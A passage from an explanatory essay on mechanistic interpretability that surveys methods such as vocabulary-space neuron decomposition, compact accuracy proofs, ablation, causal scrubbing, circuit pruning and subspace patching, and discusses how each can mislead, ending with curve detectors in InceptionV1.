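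The method showed how one layer of a language model handles negation. One feature in that layer fires on words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". It depends on two kinds of input together, a negation and a feature that promotes negative words, and neither has much effect alone. Two patterns approximate this feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 counting only the positions where the feature is active. Across the models tested, two patterns reached a correlation above 0.75 on active positions for most features. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained, so the patterns could still miss many exceptions.

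The main limit is that most existing models don't have bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues argue that developers could adopt them with little loss in performance compared with the layers in current use. Even with bilinear layers, the researcher has to choose an output to explain. In a shallow network this can be a digit or a word, but in a deeper one Pearce and colleagues take it from a sparse autoencoder, which someone has to train on data.

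### Neuron weights as lists of words

A common technique for existing language models is to translate a neuron's weights into words. A language model's last step multiplies its activations by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Multiplying a neuron's weights by the same matrix also scores every token, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the neuron reads or promotes. If a neuron has several functions, the list can mix unrelated tokens.

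Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) present ROTATE, a method for separating these functions, in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They had noticed that neurons with one clear concept tend to give a few tokens extreme scores and the rest scores close to average. ROTATE starts from a neuron's weights and, without running the model on any text, searches for a nearby direction with more extreme scores. It then hides the tokens that stand out, so that the next search finds a different direction, and repeats this 50 times. Each direction it finds is called a *vocabulary channel*.

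Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote 40 examples that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly, on average, to the examples that fitted. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of descriptions based on sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% of random ones. Removing a channel from a neuron's weights stopped the neuron from responding to inputs that matched the channel and hardly changed its response to others.

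The combined descriptions did particularly well on moderate activations. In Llama, a language model judge preferred them to descriptions based on top-activating text in 63% to 69% of comparisons on examples ranked 100th to 500th by activation. A second function might appear in these examples if it never activates the neuron fully, so the method could complement reading a unit's strongest examples.

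These results are fairly weak evidence for a local rule, though. A channel can pass the test even if the neuron ignores many of the examples that fit its description. The descriptions also depend partly on data, because the language model that wrote them was given top-activating text as well as each channel's words. The method generally worked better in the middle and later layers, where a model's internal directions line up better with its vocabulary. Finally, a list of tokens can describe "fires on colour words" but has no obvious way to express a relation such as "this token is the same as the one before last".

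### Proofs about every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a network's weights to prove a lower bound on its accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so most of its attention goes to the largest, and it copies whatever it attends to.

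There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all. Doing so gives each network's exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but doesn't show how the network works. Shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs at once. For example, the form of these networks guarantees that a network is right on a sequence of four different numbers if it is right on certain simpler sequences. These use at most three of the four numbers and repeat some of them.

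| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse the parts of the network separately and check simple sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of how the head attends and copies | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because no explanation accounts for every weight, and a proof has to cover the worst values the unexplained part could take. When several matrices are multiplied together, their unexplained parts may nearly cancel in practice, but unless the explanation shows why, the proof has to allow for them adding up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

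*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade mechanistic explanations, because a faithful explanation should allow a proof that is both short and tight. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. When a proof simplified the head's attention to a single pattern, its guarantee tended to be better in networks where that pattern was more dominant.

A short proof with a good guarantee is also evidence against a complete lookup table, which no test of outputs can rule out. If a network stored millions of unrelated entries, a proof would have to check them one at a time. (These particular networks couldn't have done so anyway, since each has only 8,320 weights.)

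A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy doesn't rule out memorised exceptions. The network could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, compared with a true average of about 13,000, and the guarantee doesn't identify any of them. The proofs also apply only to very small networks. Researchers would have to extend them to networks with several layers and ordinary neurons, where the leftovers have more chances to add up.

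### Whether activations could be enough

Reading weights is so laborious that most researchers study activations instead. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq (2025) argue in *activation space interpretability may be doomed* that this can produce features of the activations that aren't features of the model, by which they mean the quantities that the model's later computations use.

Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features tends to learn one for each combination, because then only one feature is active at a time, whereas separate features for colour and shape would require two to be active. The "red square" feature would then fit the data perfectly, but the rest of the model never uses it as a single feature.

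Another of their examples is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten, the one that comes close to x². The activations also vary in other ways, as a by-product of how the neurons approximate the curve, and a researcher analyzing the activations can mistake these variations for features. The researcher has to look at the weights leading out of the layer to find the sum that the next layer uses.

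Activations can also contain patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. If two inputs always lie on a curve, many of the activations that depend on them will also lie on a curve, even if the model doesn't use the relationship between the inputs.

In the comments, one reader replies that someone could in principle discover the separation of colour and shape from the activations alone, but the response is that finding the structure there doesn't show that the model uses it. The same reader suggests that the post has no decisive argument against the approach, and is told that this is why its title includes "may be". Another reader objects that some of the examples describe an autoencoder that finds the right features but divides them up differently from the model. That seems a fair description of the coloured shapes. This difference would matter a great deal to someone who wants to change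 what the model does with red, though little to someone who only wants to detect red squares.

The argument is convincing for activations from one layer studied in isolation, and the feature that turns off on "short" is a good example. The problem is less serious for neurons, because a neuron is part of the model whether or not anyone has described it correctly. Reading the weights is one remedy among several. Chughtai and Bushnaq also suggest methods that compare several layers, and an experimenter can change an activation and see whether later layers respond.

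### Weights that connect features by accident

The toy units are easy to read partly because every input has a known meaning and a separate connection. In a dense language model, superposition removes both advantages. A neuron's inputs are a shared set of numbers in which many features overlap, so a weight meant for one feature also picks up others. Gao and colleagues suggest that sparse models might help researchers study these *interference weights*.

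Suppose feature A points in the direction (1, 0) and feature B in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron with a cut-off of 0.7 has the weights (1, 0). A contributes 1 to the neuron's total, and B contributes 0.6 because the two directions overlap. B alone never activates the neuron, but B together with a weak A, at 0.2, gives 0.8 and activates it. Someone who reads only the weights will find a substantial connection from B. That connection affects the output only when B occurs with a weak A, and the weights don't show how often that happens.

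With thousands of features, a neuron has thousands of such connections. Gao and colleagues note this problem in earlier circuits from production language models, where the weights between features were so noisy that researchers had to go back to running the model on inputs to work out which ones mattered for each prompt.

Even when the weights are easy to read, it matters which inputs occur. In the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, one neuron fits two gates. Its weights determine what it would output on the combination that no input produces, but that output has no effect on what the network does. The weights of the comparator with exceptions show immediately that *gag* and *bed* are the exceptions, but not whether those windows make up one in ten of the inputs it will receive or one in a million.

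The meaning of a weight also depends on what it connects to. We can interpret M(a) only because we know that its input stands for the letter a. Deep inside a network, a unit's inputs are other units, so a researcher who reads "fur plus snout" from the weights is assuming that the earlier units detect fur and snouts. In the string circuit, Gao and colleagues could trace the connections back to the tokens. Where that isn't possible, a description of the last step is only as reliable as the descriptions of the units that feed it.

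## Removing or replacing parts of the computation

A researcher who can't trace a unit's weights back to the input can still interfere with the unit while the network runs. If the unit computes a rule and later layers rely on the result, removing the unit's signal should make the output worse where it depends on the rule and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

### Four ways to interfere with a unit

*Zero ablation* sets the unit to zero on every input. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average value over a dataset, and *resampling ablation* sets it to its value on another input chosen at random. *Activation patching*, the swap between two runs that Geiger and colleagues use, also takes the value from another input, but the researcher chooses that input deliberately, usually so that it differs from the original in one respect.

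Suppose the toy comparator sits inside a larger network that uses its output. If "the ends match" is the mechanism, the results should look like this:

| Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The network treats every window as if its ends differed, so it goes wrong only on windows with equal ends |
| Mean ablation | The unit outputs 0.1 on every window, so the network can't tell equal ends from unequal ones |
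| Swap the value from *gag* into *dad* | No change, because the rule is true of both |
| Swap the value from *bed* into *dad* | The network treats *dad* as if its ends differed |

The toy table and the middle-letter detector would give the same results on the training windows, because their outputs there are identical to the comparator's. Replacing a unit's output tests what the rest of the network does with it. The researcher also has to change the unit's inputs to learn how it produces that output.

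The choice of replacement value also matters. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling because the usual claim is that a unit carries no information relevant to the task, whereas zero and mean ablation test whether a slightly different model still works. Suppose a unit always lies between 9 and 11, and a later neuron needs an input of at least 8 to function. Zeroing the unit breaks the neuron on every input, even if the variation between 9 and 11 is irrelevant to the task. Mean ablation avoids this problem but can fail in other cases. If a unit is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and the next neuron uses only its absolute value, mean ablation gives that neuron a 0, which it never normally receives. Resampled values still have an absolute value of 1, so resampling correctly shows that the sign is irrelevant.

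An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the unit does nothing, because other units may carry the same information. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), most transcoder features had no effect when ablated one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect.

### Scrubbing whatever a hypothesis leaves out

Redwood Research combined many replacements into one test, called *causal scrubbing*. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about which part of the network computes which variable, and from what. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing each part's value with one from a random input that agrees with the original on the variable the part supposedly computes. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get their values from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well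 as before, even though it now combines values from many different inputs.

How much this proves depends on how specific the hypothesis is. Suppose the hypothesis for the toy example is that the unit's output records whether a window's first and last letters match. On *dad*, the algorithm replaces the unit's output with its output on another window whose first and last letters match, such as *gag*. The comparator, the table and the middle-letter detector all pass this test on the 200 training windows.

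The hypothesis can also include the claim that the unit reads only the end letters. The algorithm then takes the middle letter from a random training window, and in 180 of the 200 windows that letter is between c and j. The comparator still passes, but the table and the middle-letter detector stop firing on about nine in ten of the positive windows. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't separate two features that are perfectly correlated on the dataset. In this example, it can't separate them until the hypothesis includes a claim about the inputs.

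Even then, scrubbing can miss memorised exceptions. The comparator with two exceptions does not fire on *gag*, but only 5% of the borrowed middle letters are *a*, so the scrubbed unit nearly always fires there, matching the rule. If the researcher scores the scrubbed output against the rule, the unit seems to follow the rule more closely than it does. Comparing the scrubbed output with the unit's own output on *gag* would reveal the exception.

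On real networks, the scores tend to fall as hypotheses become more detailed. One small transformer classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Redwood Research proposed that two of its attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that the depth never becomes negative. The scrubbed network recovered 88% of the original performance when the hypothesis also stated how the first two heads got their information, and 84% when it did so for the third head instead. With both details included, it recovered 72%. (The scale runs from 0% for shuffled labels to 100% for the intact network.)

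For induction heads in a two-layer model, the textbook account recovered only 35%. A revised account, which let the heads compare three tokens at a time and let information arrive by several other routes, recovered 86%.

In the comments on the work, one of its authors writes that these results helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability, because its explanations kept turning out to be unfaithful. According to another comment, explanations of some toy networks, such as those for modular addition, hold up well. The percentages are also admittedly hard to interpret. A score of 86% might mean the hypothesis is roughly right on every input, or exactly right on most inputs and wrong on the rest.

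### A predicate for when one weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from a single weight and ask on which inputs it matters, whereas causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis about a whole behaviour. They studied four language models: the sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori (2026) trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. Their procedure has four steps.

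1. Set the weight to zero and record, at each position in a body of text, how much the model's next-token prediction changes.
2. Give another language model the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with up to eight tokens of context on either side. It writes 100 candidate *predicates*, short Python functions that return true or false for a position.
3. For each predicate, remove the weight everywhere except where the predicate is true, and measure the model's prediction error. Then do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the predicate is false.
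4. Keep the predicate with the best score.

Let E₀ be the intact model's average error and E₁ its error with the weight removed everywhere. Let E_f be the error when the weight is present only where predicate f is true, and E_not-f the error when it is present only where f is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (E_f − E₀) / (E₁ − E₀)

inverse = 1 − (E_not-f − E₀) / (E₁ − E₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the predicate is true lowers the error to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.0095, so the inverse is 0.05. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75.

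A predicate that is always true would have perfect recovery, and its inverse would have zero recovery, because restoring the weight nowhere has no effect. To exclude such predicates, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any that is true at more than half the positions. A predicate that picks positions at random then scores at most about 0.5.

The best of 100 candidates on one body of text may have scored well partly by luck, so the researchers scored the winners again on text that the predicate-writing model had not seen. The strictest measure, the *robust* rate, counts a weight only if its average score over ten samples of unseen text clears the threshold and is reliably above that of an uninterpretable weight.

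| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust, ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, about one weight in eight in Pythia-70m appears to have a simple description. Almost none of these descriptions survive the strictest test. The sparse models also lose more than half of theirs, although what remains is well above the dense models. (The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, a range that matches none of these columns.)

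The ordering of the four models is better established than the percentages. Replacing the language model that writes the predicates changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always did better. A weight that fails may also have a clear role that the predicates can't express, such as responding to references to people.

### Several roles inside one neuron

A rule for a whole neuron can miss differences between its individual weights. One neuron in the Python model fires mainly on numbers, so "the current token is a number" is a natural local rule for it. The neuron has nine nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained a separate predicate for each. Some cover one-digit numbers, others cover two-digit or three-digit numbers, and some are more general. The neuron's response to numbers is therefore a sum of narrower responses, and changing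 one weight might affect its response to three-digit numbers but not to other numbers.

A neuron in the sparse story model fires on verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 of its 86 nonzero input weights with the largest effects. Six raise the activation on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops. The description "fires on speech verbs" matches what the neuron does but omits the weights that stop it from firing on similar words. Not all 20 predicates passed the threshold, so this breakdown is partly a matter of judgement.

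Whether a weight seems interpretable can depend on the size of the input window. One weight in the string-closing circuit helps stop the model from closing a string too early. Its best score was −0.98 when the predicate could use only the current token, and +0.83 when the predicate could look back up to eight tokens. A negative score means that restoring the weight where the predicate is true did more harm than leaving it out, or that restoring it everywhere else worked better than the intact model. No one-token rule could have worked, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string.

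These predicates describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes there. A score of 0.75 also allows a quarter of the weight's effect to fall outside the predicate, and that quarter could include many memorised exceptions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim took all their new text from the same distribution as the original, so they didn't test whether the predicates hold under distribution shift. A predicate that tracks a correlated feature could therefore pass every one of their tests.

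### Circuits for a nonsense task

Removing one weight barely disturbs a network, but Gao and colleagues removed nearly all of a network's nodes to find a circuit. They trained an on–off switch for every node so that as few nodes as possible stayed on while the task error remained low. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the intact model severely damaged its performance on the task. However, a network with almost all of its nodes removed may no longer work the way the original did.

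Drori trained the story models in a replication of this work. As in Gao and colleagues' work, the circuits looked interpretable and were usually smaller in sparse models than in dense ones. But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task. In the normal task, the model reads a short clause about someone with a male or female name and continues it with "he" or "she". In the nonsense task, the right answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the training data would teach a model to do this, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes did it with over 95% accuracy. The normal task needed about ten nodes, so circuit size gives some warning, but 30 nodes is still very small.

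This can happen because removing a node can itself change the output. Suppose that after a male name, node A raises the score for "is" by 3 and node B lowers it by 3. These effects cancel in the intact model, leaving no preference for "is", but if pruning removes B and keeps A, the remaining circuit strongly favours "is". A search over thousands of nodes can find many such cancellations to undo.

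Pruning can also change what a node responds to. In one pruned circuit, a node was negative on female names and near zero elsewhere, but in the intact model it was positive on male names. Another node distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but its activation in the intact model did not predict whether a sentence was a question. An attention head that normally attends to the name instead spread its attention evenly over all tokens in the pruned model, where the only signals left for it to copy came from names anyway. Labels based on these nodes' activity in the pruned model would therefore misdescribe what they do in the original.

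The most worrying result comes from a pronoun task. The model has to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right pronoun refers to the first person. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could answer correctly either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. On prompts where both people had the same gender, the intact model still gave the right answer 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second name alone.

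Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the required error. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts because they based the pronoun on the second name. The supposed mechanism found by pruning therefore relied on a correlation in the prompts that the original model did not rely on.

### How far the objection reaches

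These results are stronger evidence against the pruning procedure than against sparse models. The replication also differed from the original in ways that may have worsened its results. It used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation Gao and colleagues used, but mean ablation may have been more faithful. Its tasks were in English prose instead of Python.

The bracket-counting circuit has stronger support, because the failure it predicted on very long nested lists also appeared in the unpruned model. If the circuit existed only because of pruning, we would not expect it to predict such a specific and unusual failure in the intact model. This is good evidence for the averaging step, but not for every node in the circuit. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

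There are several possible repairs:

- **Freeze the scaling.** Language models rescale their activations before each layer. After pruning, the activations are smaller and the model amplifies them more, so a few weak nodes can dominate the output. Fixing the scale at its original value prevents this, but it produced much larger circuits and mixed results. In the replication, it improved performance on same-gender prompts for a larger model and worsened it for a smaller one.
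- **Ablate random subsets.** Instead of removing everything outside the circuit at once, a researcher can remove a different random part each time. In the example with A and B, the circuit that contains only A would then fail about half the time, whenever B happened to remain. A circuit that truly does the work should succeed whichever other nodes are present.
- **Let an adversary choose.** A second search can look for the subset whose removal does the most damage. This needs limits, because an adversary free to choose a new subset for every input could break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. Making it choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs reduces this problem.

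Redwood Research suggests a related method in which an adversary adds detail to a hypothesis in whatever way changes the scrubbed performance most. This would help with models that contain a rule and separate parts that suppress it, because a hypothesis that covers the rule but omits the suppression can make the rule seem to explain more than it does.

Comparing a circuit with a random one is easier, but it is a weak check. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), trained circuits in an image model agreed with the full model on about 90% of images, compared with at most 67.9% for random circuits of the same size. The nonsense circuit would probably beat random circuits too, because a search selected it. Running the same search on a nonsense task is a fairer comparison.

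A good score on one kind of intervention doesn't guarantee a good score on another. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares ten methods of ranking a model's parts. Methods whose circuits did better in patching tests tended to do worse when used to choose which parts of a model to delete permanently (rank correlation −0.78). That result comes from one model, one benchmark and one random seed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes cases where two circuits with little overlap both preserve performance on a task, so a circuit that passes a test may be only one of several that would.

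### A swap that opens an unused route

Activation patching replaces activations with values from real inputs instead of removing them entirely. It can still mislead when the researcher swaps a *direction* (a weighted sum of several units) instead of a whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network small enough to work through by hand.

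The network takes a number x and outputs the same number. It has three hidden units,

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

and its output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ also equals x, but it is *disconnected*, because the output gives it no weight. The unit h₂ is *dormant*: it could affect the output, but it is zero on every input.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 3. Swapping h₁ alone changes nothing, because the output ignores it. Swapping h₂ alone changes nothing either, because it is zero in both runs. Now swap the sum h₁ + h₂ and leave the difference h₁ − h₂ as it was. The sum becomes 3 and the difference stays at 1, so h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. The output is

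y = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3,

exactly as if the experimenter had swapped the input. The sum passes the swap test perfectly, although h₃, which carries the signal in normal operation, still has its old value. The variation in h₁ has switched on h₂, which no input ever does. If the experimenter swaps h₁ and h₂ in full, the effect disappears again, because h₂ goes back to zero.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads that pass the position of the repeated name to later heads. A layer of neurons between them seems to contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues took sentences with the names in opposite orders and searched that layer for a direction where swapping the activity along it between sentences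 would make the model predict the wrong name. For comparison, they also searched the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

| What they swapped | Average fall in the model's preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
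| The disconnected part alone | 0% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the later heads can't read | 127.5% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name. The direction in the neuron layer has a substantial effect, but swapping the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly helps the model. Most of the effect also depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Neither is true of the direction in the residual stream. The neuron layer can contain many disconnected directions because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later layers.

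The conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), extends this to facts. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that could make the model complete a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" with another landmark's location, although swapping the whole layer had almost no effect. They also proved that each swap along such a direction corresponds to a small permanent change in the layer's weights. This may explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them, and it means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

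### Whether the unused route is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both this reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises.)

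The small network shows why the definition is open to dispute. Its output can also be written as

y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃.

On this reading, the sum does carry x to the output, but the difference always cancels it. Swapping the sum alone breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, where rotating the hidden units can exchange the illusory direction and the real one.

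The objection is less convincing for the neuron layer in GPT-2. Their argument implies that nearly any such layer between two communicating parts of a model should contain a direction like this, and it would be strange if training had built a perfectly cancelling pair into all of them. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which contain nothing learned about names. This suggests that the effect comes from the layer's position and size. Still, the dispute is partly about what counts as a mechanism, and someone who only wants to control the model may be satisfied with a direction that works.

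A researcher who finds a direction by optimising its effect should also swap the whole component, remove the disconnected part of the direction, and check that the rest of the direction varies with the local rule on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places that all the relevant information must pass through, such as the residual stream, because the information then has no route around the swap.

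### Averages that combine two mechanisms

Researchers usually average the effect of a swap or ablation over many prompts, and even when the intervention is well chosen, the average can differ from the effect on every individual prompt. Suppose zeroing a unit lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 2 points on half the prompts and has no effect on the other half. The average fall is 1 point, which suggests that the unit contributes moderately everywhere, but it may be essential to one mechanism and irrelevant to another. The average fall would also be 1 point if zeroing the unit lowered the preference by 2 points on three-quarters of the prompts and raised it by 2 on the rest.

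*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a real case from the same name-completion task. A sparse autoencoder feature appeared important when researchers ablated it and averaged the effect over all the prompts. Its activations showed that it contributed in only one of the two sentence patterns, which differ in the order of the names. The average was correct, but it was too broad to say that the feature "helps find the right name". The same problem arises with *steering*, where researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one test on questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as they added more of the direction, but the response fell on a significant fraction of individual examples.

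Reporting the variance alongside the average helps, because a single mechanism with a steady effect should produce similar changes on similar prompts. But high variance doesn't identify the cause, and a researcher who tries enough ways of dividing the prompts will eventually find one that seems to explain it. It is safer to decide in advance how to divide them, based on the rule and the alternatives to it. For the sentences about Leo and Mia, that would have meant reporting same-gender and opposite-gender prompts separately from the start.

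## Curve detectors, one family of units tested in many ways

Every kind of test described so far can miss something, so the strongest evidence for a local rule should come from many tests on the same units. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 probably come closest to this. A team based at OpenAI spent months testing how ten of these neurons respond to images. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network builds the detectors (*Curve Circuits*, 2021).

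The team chose curves partly for convenience. Nearly everyone accepts that image networks contain edge detectors, and a curve detector is only a modest step beyond one. Artificial curves are easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels that a researcher can trace their connections back to the input.

### Four claims about ten neurons

The ten neurons are in a layer called 3b, and each fires less as a curve rotates away from its preferred orientation. The team separated four claims that someone might be making by saying that these neurons detect curves:

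- *Causality*: the curve makes the neuron fire, and not something else that tends to appear with curves.
- *Generality*: the neuron responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- *Purity*: the neuron has no meaningful second function.
- *Family*: together, the neurons cover every orientation.

If the causality claim is true, the neuron isn't following a correlated feature. Generality is evidence against a lookup table, and purity means the neuron isn't polysemantic. None of the claims is directly about memorised exceptions.

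### Eight hundred photographs

The team studied neuron 379 of the layer, written 3b:379, in the most detail. It fires in about 11% of cases across the training images, usually weakly, and activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. The team therefore divided the activations into bands and drew the same number of images from each. One member then sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The categories were curves, imperfect curves (too flat, slightly rotated or interrupted by an angle), images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

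Nearly all the images with strong activations showed curves. This is good evidence about the neuron's main function, but the sample is too small to rule out a rare second function. Even if all 800 images had come from the strong bands and all had shown curves, up to about 0.4% of strong activations could still have another cause.

The weak activations are harder to interpret. Many images that activated the neuron were labelled as having no curve. Strong activations are also so rare that most images labelled as curves would fall in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The team didn't publish precision and recall, because labelling errors in that range could dominate the recall figure.

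Instead, they estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's expected activation, which weights every firing by its strength. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on 900 patches and at strength 100 on another 100. The strong firings are 10% of all firings but contribute 53% of the total activation (10,000 of 19,000).

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's activation. The team suggests that the rest comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That may well be right, but 55% is not high, and a weak second function could also account for some of the rest. However, the measure may understate the importance of strong activations, since some later steps in the network keep only the highest value in a region.

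### Why the neuron isn't a clock detector

Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so the neuron might detect clocks and respond to curves only because clocks are round. To test this, the team used *attribution*, which divides a neuron's activation among its inputs. This is simple for 3b:379 because its value, before negatives are set to zero, is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, 3a. Multiplying each 3a activation by its weight gives that activation's exact contribution.

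The team then generated images to excite the 3a neurons with the largest contributions. These images showed the curves in the photographs, which is evidence that the rim of the clock activates the neuron and the rest of the clock matters much less.

They also applied this method to images that had activated the neuron but the labeller had put in the "no curve" group. Many seemed to contain subtle curves, which the labeller had found hard to judge because of afterimages from looking at hundreds of curves.

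This second use of attribution is less convincing. The method draws whatever the contributing neurons respond to, so if an early curve detector misfires on noise, it will draw a curve there too. The method can show that early curve detectors caused the activation, but not that the photograph contains a curve. Labels from a second person would be better evidence.

Feature visualisation also supports the causality claim. It always produced curves for these neurons, even when the team rewarded varied images. This would be weak evidence on its own, because Geirhos and colleagues built a donut unit with a misleading visualisation. But that unit would have failed the labelling test, because the labeller would have found feathers in the images that activated it most strongly.

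### Drawn curves and angles

Drawing curves with no clock around them is the most direct way to test whether a neuron responds to curves rather than clocks. The team drew curves that varied in orientation and curvature, and some of them raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The strongest responses came from curves like those in the neuron's visualisation. The neurons also kept responding when the colour changed and across a wide range of radii.

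These results are strong evidence against a clock detector. Because the drawings weren't in the training data, the results also make a lookup table very unlikely, but are weaker evidence about memorised exceptions.

A curve detector also responds somewhat to a straight edge at the right orientation, so it might simply fire on any shape that contains such an edge. To check this, the team tested angles and then a series of increasingly round shapes. The neuron responded most to the angles that looked most like its preferred curve, and its response grew as the shapes became rounder. The team couldn't try every possible shape, but a plain line detector wouldn't behave like this.

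The drawings also showed that some barely visible changes in orientation or curvature shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the team calls the detectors fragile. The activation does fall as a curve rotates away from the preferred orientation, but less smoothly than the simple description suggests.

The team saw similar fragility in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. The neurons in 3b may therefore be combining their inputs correctly but receiving unreliable signals. A control unit with the same inputs would help test this explanation.

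### From edges to curves

*Curve Circuits* traces the algorithm through the network's early layers:

1. Gabor filters detect edges at particular orientations.
2. Their outputs combine into rough line detectors.
3. These help to build better line detectors and early curve detectors.
4. The lines and early curves combine into the curve detectors of layer 3b.

At each step, the positive weights follow the shape that the later neuron detects. Olah notes in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that early curve detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron.

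A simplified calculation shows why angles and edges also produce some activation. Suppose a neuron compares a line with a curve at five points, where the curve's directions are −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Each point contributes 1 if the line there has the same direction as the curve, 0.5 if it is 20 degrees off, and 0 if 40 degrees off or more. The neuron subtracts 1.5 from the total and outputs zero if the result is negative.

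| Shape | Contributions from the five points | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Angle with arms at −20 and 20 degrees | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Straight line at 0 degrees | 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Straight line at 40 degrees | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The neuron responds to a straight line only within a narrow range of orientations, more strongly to an angle, and most strongly to a curve. The team's experiments found the same order. The weak responses to lines and angles are therefore what we would expect from a neuron that adds up evidence for a curve. They don't require a second function, although the labels alone couldn't have settled that.

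The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, too many to explain one by one. But many of its neurons are approximately rotated copies of one another, so someone who understands one copy mostly understands the rest. This repetition reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

### Building the detectors by hand

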